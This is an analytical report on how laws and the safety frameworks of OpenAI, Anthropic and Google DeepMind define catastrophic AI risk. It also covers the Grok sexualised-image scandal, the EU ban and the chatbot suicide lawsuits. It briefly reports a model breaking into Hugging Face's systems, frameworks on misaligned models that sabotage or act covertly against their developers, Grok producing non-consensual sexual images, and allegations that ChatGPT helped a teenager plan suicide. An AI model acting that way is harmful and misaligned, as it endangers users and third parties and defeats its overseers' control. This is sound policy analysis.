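Companies have weak financial reasons to prevent very rare disasters. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion releases a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that causes $400 billion in damage. The expected loss to society is $400 million a year. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $20 million a year. If safeguards that removed the risk cost $100 million a year, society would benefit from them, but the company would lose money by paying for them. Its managers may also never see a warning, because the attack has not happened before. With the medicine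 advice, they would start to receive complaints and lawsuits after the first few deaths.

A narrow definition also keeps the duties manageable. A developer that had to assess every way its model might hurt somebody could easily give too little attention to biological weapons.

Politicians also find it easier to agree about mass casualties than about discrimination. SB 53 is in force, while Colorado's 2024 Act against algorithmic discrimination never took effect. An earlier version of SB 53 passed one committee by 10 votes to 0, according to the California State Assembly. Its sponsor later made concessions to opponents, which included dropping independent audits and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. But the casualty threshold fell from more than 100 deaths to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Opponents therefore seem to have been more concerned with which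 companies the law covered and what they had to do than with the number of victims.

### Objections to the threshold

The threshold can prioritize a smaller expected harm over a larger one. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people amounts to 10 expected deaths a year, while the chatbot's medical advice kills 60. SB 53 requires developers to assess the risk of the attack but not of the advice.

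Supporters could reply that other laws deal with everyday harm. Fisher Phillips' *New York governor signs sweeping AI safety law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws, which focus on matters such as bias and discrimination. SB 53 also leaves duties under other laws in place. Bank supervisors could make the same argument about fair lending, and in both cases it depends on the other laws being adequate. Families could sue over the medicine deaths, but they would first have to find out that the chatbot's advice was to blame, and no single family would see the pattern.

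The single-incident condition keeps the law limited to catastrophes. Without it, almost any product with a billion users might eventually pass 50 deaths. Legislators could instead add up deaths within a year that have the same cause in the model. That would cover the 60 hospitals but not unrelated accidents. The medicine deaths would still be excluded unless legislators also extended the list of conduct.

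Some critics think the law is weak even against the catastrophes it covers. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The whistleblower rules have the same limits as the definition. They protect safety staff who report a danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act. An employee who noticed the pattern in the medicine deaths would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

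## Safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

California requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them write it themselves. Several developers had frameworks before any law required one. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to September 2023. OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

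In its safety framework, each company decides in advance how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports that companies also set out when they would halt development, how often they will test their models and how they will avoid underestimating what a model can do.

### How a capability threshold works

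OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds for each danger the company tracks. A model with "High" capability makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, while one with "Critical" capability could open an unprecedented one. In biology, a model reaches High if it can help someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can use tools to make a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

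A new model goes through these steps:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because an attacker might get past the refusals.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for further evidence, such as laboratory studies.
3. If the model has reached High, staff list the ways it could lead to severe harm and the safeguards against each. They might train it to refuse certain requests, monitor its use or check customers' identities.
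4. The group recommends whether to release the model, and the chief executive or a delegate decides.

A Critical model also needs safeguards during development. In the 2025 text, OpenAI committed to halting further development of such a model until it had specified those safeguards.

The companies classify a model as high-risk before anyone has used it, so no one has to be harmed first. The Dutch and Australian welfare agencies, by contrast, could have learned from thousands of complaints, but they had no threshold that would have made them stop.

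OpenAI acknowledges that the tests measure proxies. A model that does well on questions about laboratory work may not be able to guide a novice through it. OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Canadian departments do the opposite when they can't answer a question and choose the lowest-scoring option.

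### Five tests for a tracked risk

OpenAI counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It says it set the bar high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. To be tracked, a risk must also pass four other tests, and each of the five removes something:

- **Plausible.** OpenAI must be able to identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm. This removes vague fears, along with any real danger whose path nobody has worked out yet.
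- **Measurable.** OpenAI must have, or be able to create, tests that closely follow the potential for harm. Nuclear weapons could easily kill thousands, but OpenAI only researches this risk, partly because it can't study the subject fully without classified information.
- **Severe.** This removes the invented waterworks accident that injured 60 people, and the 60 deaths from a chatbot's medical advice. It also removes the 100,000 wrongly refused benefit claims. Each claimant would have to lose $2 million for the total to reach $200 billion.
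- **Net new.** The outcome must be one that people could not bring about with the tools of 2021 and no frontier AI. This removes a repeat of Robodebt, which needed only simple arithmetic. An old crime can still pass if AI lets new kinds of people commit it, or makes it possible at a new scale or cost.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People must feel the harm at once, or there must be no feasible way to prevent it from becoming inevitable. This removes damage that builds up slowly while somebody could still correct it, such as a CV-ranking tool that gradually shuts parents out of local jobs.

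Three categories passed in 2025: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research.

Each test is a reasonable way for a company to decide where to look first, but a risk has to pass all of them. Some of the harm to Robodebt's victims was irreversible, but that alone would not have qualified it under a scheme that also requires thousands of casualties. The measurability test also favours dangers that the company already knows how to test for. OpenAI partly makes up for this with a second list of "Research Categories", where it mainly commits to developing better tests and descriptions of the threat.

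The definition also covers only deaths, grave injuries and financial losses. It excludes people who lose a right, such as the right to a fair hearing or an honest election, unless that loss leads to one of these harms.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a category until April 2025, when it removed it, saying that the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm and that persuasion did not fit the criteria. It didn't say which of the five tests persuasion had failed. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and pointed to its rules against political manipulation, its investigations of influence operations, and its support for standards and state laws that help people find out where a picture or video came from.

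This argument has some merit. An experiment can measure how far a chatbot shifts the opinions of 1,000 volunteers, but the chatbot's effect on an election also depends on who uses it, what else voters read and how social media companies react. A developer cannot measure all of that before release.

OpenAI could have worked on society-wide solutions and also kept persuasion as a category. Under the 2025 framework, no level of persuasive ability is enough by itself to make the company withhold a model. Investigations usually start after the misuse has happened. Suppose a criminal group uses a chatbot to talk 100,000 retired people into putting $3,000 each into a worthless fund. The victims lose $300 million, far below OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI might find the group and close its accounts, but many of the victims would already have paid.

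### OpenAI's second framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It is OpenAI's official framework under California's law and a public summary of the one it needs for the EU's Code of Practice. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

OpenAI uses two definitions at once. The newer framework takes its casualty and property figures from California's law but mentions only deaths, not serious injuries. It introduces the figures with "including", so its definition may be wider than this example.

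The lower figures make little difference to how OpenAI grades a model. In biology and cybersecurity, the upper two of the three new tiers repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. A model that helps a novice make a known biological weapon gets the same grade whether the definition requires 50 deaths or several thousand. The figure matters more when OpenAI chooses which dangers to grade.

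Manipulation reappears in this second document because the EU's Code specifies it as a risk. OpenAI describes three tiers for each of the other three risks the Code specifies, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. It says it estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks, but is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation.

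OpenAI's fuller, unpublished framework might contain the measurable tiers the Code requires for manipulation, but the public description suggests the company doesn't yet have a settled method. OpenAI has put manipulation back on its list of risks because of a legal duty, but it hasn't set a level of ability that would stop a release.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: one of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence suggested that another model, Astra, might have Critical cyber capability. OpenAI had paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run of that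 kind on hold. It had also made monitoring compulsory for much of its training and testing, which adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI thinks the framework, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fits the systems the company is building.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised framework by early December. In its 28 September post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company said it was still "working on a framework" for its training practices. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, about safeguards at each stage from research to release.

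Meanwhile, OpenAI has had to apply the 2025 text to a model that reached Critical, although in that text the company expected to update the framework before this happened. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached Critical. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions.

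The label led OpenAI to delay work and spend money on safeguards. But the public could not compare those safeguards with a standard OpenAI had set beforehand. The 2025 framework details security practices for High models, while for Critical models it requires only that OpenAI specify a standard before continuing.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets an even higher bar for the harm it counts. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), catastrophic risk means the most severe potential harms from AI, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic gives no number of victims and says it deals with the thresholds in laws such as California's in separate documents. The policy has four capability thresholds:

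- **Known weapons.** The model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
- **New weapons.** The model can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.
- **Misaligned AI in important roles.** People rely on AI systems so heavily, and give them so much access, that the systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
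- **Automated research.** AI can replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or dramatically accelerates AI progress.

Cyberattacks, one of OpenAI's three tracked categories, have no threshold of their own here. Nor does manipulation.

The last threshold shows that a capability threshold need not identify any particular victim. Anthropic counts progress as dramatically accelerated if it observes or expects twice the normal rate and automated research plausibly explains much of the increase. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, the doubled rate would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase, since two years' progress would fit into one. Faster research doesn't injure anyone directly, but Anthropic worries that it would make the other dangers arrive before anyone had prepared for them.

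Anthropic said on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's securities filing, which bases the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the company's overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going. A company that waited for measurable harm, as bank and welfare agencies often do, could not have declared the threshold met this early.

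### Google DeepMind and manipulation

Google DeepMind's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, are the levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no extra precautions. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and misaligned models, and gives no minimum number of victims.

That version also added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if people could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing extra harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind added manipulation five months after OpenAI removed persuasion. The two companies were looking at similar technology but differed in what they were willing to treat as a measurable, severe risk.

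The 100,000 retired people in the hypothetical fraud might still not count under Google DeepMind's framework, because the company would have to decide whether advice about savings is a high-stakes situation and whether losing $300 million is severe. But the framework would at least give its staff a reason to test how manipulative the model was before releasing it. OpenAI's 2025 framework would not, and Anthropic's policy has no threshold for manipulation either.

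| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | existential threats, destabilised global systems and similar harms | severe harm, with no fixed figure |
| Main categories | biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | known weapons, new weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misaligned AI |
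| Manipulation | removed | no threshold | has its own threshold |
| Who decides on release | chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse the decision | chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and a trust | internal governance bodies |
| What the company publishes | test results and reasons for release, with redactions | Risk Reports every three to six months, with redactions | model documentation and safety reports |
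| Outside checks | when OpenAI thinks them warranted and feasible | compulsory in some cases | outside testers for some models |

### Smaller harms and usage policies

All three companies also work on harms below these thresholds. Anthropic handles them through its Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers, and its research on AI's effects on society. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and the company also studies bias and users' emotional well-being. *Safety*, OpenAI's list of announcements, includes new protections for teenagers and an updated Model Spec in October 2026.

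These measures probably affect far more people each day than the catastrophe thresholds do. A model that refuses to write a threatening letter protects someone, however the company classifies the refusal. But while OpenAI's framework requires it to hold back a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, neither that framework nor Anthropic's sets a rate of biased rankings or wrong medical advice above which the company may not release a model.

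A usage policy also mainly restricts customers. If the criminal group in the investment fraud breaks the rules, the company can close its accounts. But someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together has broken no rule, so if the answer is wrong, the remedy has to come from better training, better testing or the courts. A usage policy protects people who never use the product even less. The retailer's 400 job applicants accepted no terms of service and may not know which company's model ranked them.

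Putting every minor fault through the same process as a biological weapons risk would be unreasonable, because the Safety Advisory Group would have hundreds of faults to consider and less time for each. A company could instead set a few lower thresholds for common harms, with lighter duties. For instance, it could make promises that ordinary users could check, such as publishing error rates for medical questions and delaying a release if a new model did worse than the old one.

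### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. Company leaders appoint its members for one-year terms. OpenAI specifies that these leaders can make decisions without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A board committee oversees the leaders' decisions, and the board can reverse them. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework.

The strength of this process depends on the people who carry it out. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists. The framework guarantees the Safety Advisory Group a role but doesn't specify how many people should prepare the evidence the group reads.

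Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. They then send the decision and the Risk Report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee Anthropic. Anthropic also gives the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, which makes it harder for a few managers to hide bad results.

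The published version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues in eight numbered claims that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. It also lists ways the company might be wrong, for example if models have stronger covert abilities than it believes. Outside researchers can challenge these specific claims, but a benefit claimant or job applicant will learn little from the report about the risk to them, because Anthropic's policy did not require the company to assess it.

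Anthropic must get an outside review when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version omits information readers would need to judge the risk. The trust must approve the reviewer, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewer sees nearly everything and can publish criticism, but cannot block a model. The trust can also request a review at other times.

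OpenAI's two frameworks leave outside review largely to the company's discretion, though in practice it has gone further than they require. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. These organisations are experts in how AI models behave, but none represents the people a usage policy is supposed to protect. The frameworks also give those people no way to propose a new category.

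California's law can make a company's promise legally binding, depending on which document contains it. OpenAI has named its Frontier Governance Framework as the one it follows under that law. But its promise to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards is in its Preparedness Framework, so a regulator might find that stronger promise harder to enforce.

### Clauses on competitors

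The companies' commercial interests are most visible where they explain what they will do if a competitor is less careful. OpenAI's framework lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer.

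Suppose the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people is 1 in 1,000 while every developer has strict safeguards, and a careless competitor then releases a model that raises that chance to 5 in 1,000. If OpenAI relaxed its own safeguards in response, it might add only 0.2 in 1,000, because most attackers could already use the competitor's model. That is two more expected deaths a year, though OpenAI could call the increase small. If four other companies reasoned the same way and each added the same amount, the total would rise to 6 in 1,000. Each company would save money on safeguards and keep more customers, while the possible victims would face six times the original risk.

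The case for such clauses is that if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, a strict developer may lose customers without making anybody much safer. Google DeepMind said in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. But since February 2026 the company has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if it stopped and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models.

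That conclusion may be true, but it also suits a company that sells those models. Anthropic has added some protection against deciding too easily in its own favour. Both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report if a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. The company must acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own share of them is small. It also promises to delay development as needed if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, which would be hard to prove while rivals keep releasing strong models.

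Companies sometimes pause without waiting for their competitors. OpenAI made a costly pause in training in the summer of 2026, before any regulator had ordered one. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's policy expressly allows it to pause in cases the policy doesn't cover, and the company can also decide when to resume.

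## Sexualised images, chatbots and users in crisis

The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind concentrate on disasters that have not happened yet, while regulators and families have been fighting chatbot companies over harm to individuals. In the winter of 2025–26, users of xAI's chatbot Grok used it to undress women and children in photographs, and American parents were suing chatbot companies over the suicides of their teenage children. The EU's AI Act did not list either kind of product as high-risk, and no single incident came near the 50-casualty threshold in California's law.

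### How the images spread

Elon Musk's xAI also owns the social network X, where Grok has an account. Users could ask the account to alter a photo, and it posted the result publicly. In a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted about 312,000 images from the account in the nine days before 31 December 2025 and more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

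| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | Users begin asking Grok to undress people in photos |
| 31 December | Musk shares a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and requests surge |
| 8 January 2026 | X limits the account's image creation to paying users |
| 12 January | Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opens an investigation |
| 14 January | X stops the account from making images of real people in revealing clothing |
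| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation |
| 8 July | The EU adopts a ban on AI systems that make such images |
| 2 December | The ban starts to apply |

The newspaper estimated that at least 1.8 million of the images were sexualised pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse, put the total at about 3 million, including images of men and children. AI Forensics published an earlier analysis, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), on 5 January, during the surge.

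| | New York Times | CCDH | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random | more than 20,000 |
| What counted | sexual images of women | people in sexual positions, underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | people in minimal clothing |
| Share | at least 41% | 65% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million | none |

The results are closer than they first appear. In the AI Forensics sample, 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women. If each image showed one person, women in minimal clothing would appear in about 43% of all images. The newspaper used one AI model to identify images of women and another to judge whether those images were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand.

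CCDH's estimate for sexualised images of children is less certain than its estimate for all sexualised images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH classed 12,995 of its 20,000 sampled images as sexualised. A sample that size gives the overall share to within a percentage point, apart from classification errors. But only 101 of the images were sexualised pictures of children, which CCDH scaled up to more than 23,000 across the 4.6 million images Grok made in the period. With sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

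None of the studies measured consent. Their totals would include an image of a user who wanted to see himself in swimming trunks, and might include images of invented people, so nobody knows how many people Grok's images harmed.

### Harm to people who never used the tool

The people in the photos were affected persons who had no part in the requests users typed. Conger and colleagues found that they included influencers, musicians, actresses and people who seemed to be ordinary X users. According to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026), a deputy prime minister was also among them, and at the peak users were digitally undressing people without consent thousands of times an hour. A woman without an X account could become a victim if a friend had posted a picture of her. One woman who found a sexualised image of herself demanded that Grok delete it and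 wrote that she had never given permission, but the image was already public.

On 6 January, X's head of product announced that four days of heavy traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the images. Engagement measures the activity of the person who requests a picture and everyone who looks at it, but not the harm to the woman in it. Under a definition of risk that covered only X's losses, little would have seemed wrong until regulators intervened.

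The company's first restriction, on 8 January, sharply reduced the number of images but left the feature available to people who paid. After the second, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Neither restriction covered Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, but on 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that the problem continued.

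### The investigations and X's own risk reports

Regulators in several countries responded within weeks, but neither of the two main investigations has led to a published finding. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) originally covered the company's risk assessments and its duties to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and to complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The EU is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission says it is examining whether X did this properly before it built Grok into its network.

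X's risk reports suggest that the company thought about children as users but hardly at all as people whom other users might harm. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) examines all three of the company's annual reports and finds that none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The reports treated the protection of minors mainly as a matter of checking users' ages and controlling which minors could access the platform. Age checks don't protect an eight-year-old with no account when an adult uploads her school photo.

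X could argue that Grok is a separate service and did not belong in the reports. Vergnolle answers that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that platforms shouldn't be able to choose which of their features to assess. The Commission has not yet decided. She also cites a lawsuit's untested allegation that xAI left out standard safeguards, and notes that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents.

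### Why Annex III did not cover Grok

Most of the high-risk uses in Annex III involve software that helps an organisation assess people or make decisions about them, such as whether to hire them. Grok didn't decide anything about the women in the photos. Image generation fits none of the annex's eight areas, so the Commission could not have added it without new legislation.

A high-risk label would also have been a strange remedy, since testing and documentation can't make it acceptable to undress a stranger in a picture. The Act's transparency rules, which require companies to mark AI-generated pictures so that software can recognise them, help little more. The images were humiliating even though everyone on X could see that Grok had made them. The law firm Paul, Weiss also notes that generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

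### The ban in Article 5

The EU decided to prohibit such systems instead. Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain practices, and the European Parliament and Council added two more in the omnibus. One concerns realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. The other concerns child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

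A provider may not put a system on the market in either of these situations:

1. The system's purpose is to make the banned material.
2. Users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse.

The second situation covers general image generators such as Grok as well as apps built to undress people. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system in order to make the material, so accidental results don't count. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. A teenager who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photo would therefore be liable only under criminal law, if at all.

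Suppose a man uploads a colleague's holiday photo to an image editor without telling her. What he asks for determines whether the result is banned material:

| Request | Banned material? |
|---|---|
| Remove all her clothes | yes |
| The same, but standing on the moon | yes, because only the person has to look realistic |
| Put her in a bikini | no, if no intimate parts show and the pose isn't sexually explicit |
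| Draw her as an obvious cartoon | no |
| Brighten a nude photo of her that already exists | no |
| Remove more clothing from a partly nude photo | yes, if it exposes more of her intimate parts |

Many of the images behind the January estimates probably showed people in bikinis, since CCDH counted swimwear. The ban would not cover these images, even though they started the scandal. The European Parliament and Council kept it narrow to protect freedom of expression and ordinary products, such as apps for trying on clothes. A consent rule could have met this sensible concern, because a customer using such an app has agreed to see herself in a swimsuit. The colleague may still have a claim under national law on privacy or the use of her image.

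### What counts as an adequate safeguard

The recitals, which explain the ban, suggest measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and acting on reports of abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They must also account for foreseeable attempts to get around them.

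If an image editor receives 50,000 requests a week to undress somebody, a filter that stops 99% of them still lets through 500. If competitors' filters stop 99.8%, and let through only 100, the provider would struggle to call its own filter state of the art. But if 99% is the best anyone can do, the provider might comply with the ban as long as it also corrected the failures it learned about, even though the 500 people would be no better off. For general-purpose products, then, the ban works more like a duty to take care than an absolute prohibition. Unlike the laws on catastrophe, it sets no minimum number of victims.

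The Commission enforces the ban itself when a system is part of a very large platform. Under the omnibus, it starts from the platform's own risk assessment under the Digital Services Act, and X's assessment left out Grok. The EU's AI Office can still investigate separately.

The ban had little visible effect at first. Nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites remained accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reported that on the day the ban began, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were keeping such apps off their platforms. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

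Critics of the ban accept that the harm is real. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators rushed the ban through when the Act already had a procedure for reviewing its prohibitions, and that companies in the EU can still export systems that are illegal there. Vergnolle doubts whether Europe needed another rule before it had enforced its existing ones. Her case is strong for images on X, but the ban does add to the existing rules for Grok's app and website, where a person can make an image and keep it, or send it to the victim, without posting it on any platform.

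### The lawsuits over chatbots

In the chatbot cases, most of the alleged victims are users themselves. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. They allege in *Raine v. OpenAI* that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. They also say that the conversations continued even though OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm.

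OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its answer to the complaint, it argued that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he broke the terms of use by getting around its safeguards. No court appears to have ruled on the dispute. Much of what each side says could be true, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a helpline and still give dangerous answers.

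An earlier case in Florida concerned a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, before his death. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of his mother's claims to proceed, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The settlement does not establish whether the app contributed to his death.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a lawsuit by Florida in June. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports their central allegation, that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. The states allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the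 whole industry. These too are allegations, with no findings yet. A state that alleges deception can usually succeed by showing that a company misled the public, without having to prove what caused a particular death, as the Raines must.

### How many users show signs of crisis

Two months after the Raines sued, the company published estimates of how many of its users might be in danger. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives them as shares. With 800 million weekly users, the number at the time, they convert as follows:

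| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* makes the same conversion for the first two rows. The groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice.

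OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of worrying conversations, had outside mental-health experts review them, and used them to detect such conversations in real traffic. The company warns that its estimates may change considerably and that they include some false alarms, as searches for rare cases usually do. Suppose 0.10% of users are planning suicide, and the detector finds 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. It would flag 0.15% of users in total, and nearly half of those would be mistakes. The true number would be 800,000 people, not the 1.2 million flagged. OpenAI did not publish the detector's error rates, so outsiders can't make this correction.

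The figures also cover a single week. The total for a year must lie between 1.2 million, if the same people showed signs every week, and 62 million, if they were different people each time.

Even a perfect count of the people in crisis who use ChatGPT would not show how many it has harmed. Many would have had suicidal thoughts anyway, and some may use a chatbot because they are lonely or awake at night. ChatGPT might make their situation worse, make no difference, or persuade them to call a friend. To find out which outcome is most common, researchers would have to compare similar people who got different responses, or none, and follow what happened to them. OpenAI could learn something by introducing a new safeguard to randomly chosen groups of users at different times, but it would still need to find out how those users were weeks later.

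### When scattered deaths add up

A very small effect could still kill many people. If a chatbot has *N* users, a share *s* of them are at risk, and its bad answers raise each at-risk user's yearly chance of death by *r*, the expected number of extra deaths a year is *N* × *s* × *r*.

OpenAI's figure of 0.15%, applied to a billion users, gives 1.5 million people at risk. If bad answers raised their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, the chatbot would cause 150 deaths a year. An increase of about 1 in 29,000 would be enough to cause 51 deaths, and California's law sets its threshold at more than 50. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one. But like the hypothetical deaths from bad medical advice, these deaths would not meet the law's condition that they result from a single incident, and they are too few to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

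The same chatbot might also save lives. If its good answers lowered the average risk by 2 in 10,000, they would prevent 300 deaths, while its bad answers would cause 150. The company could reasonably say that the product saved lives overall, though that would not comfort the families of the 150 people who died. It would also be a poor reason to leave the bad answers alone if the company could fix them without losing the good ones.

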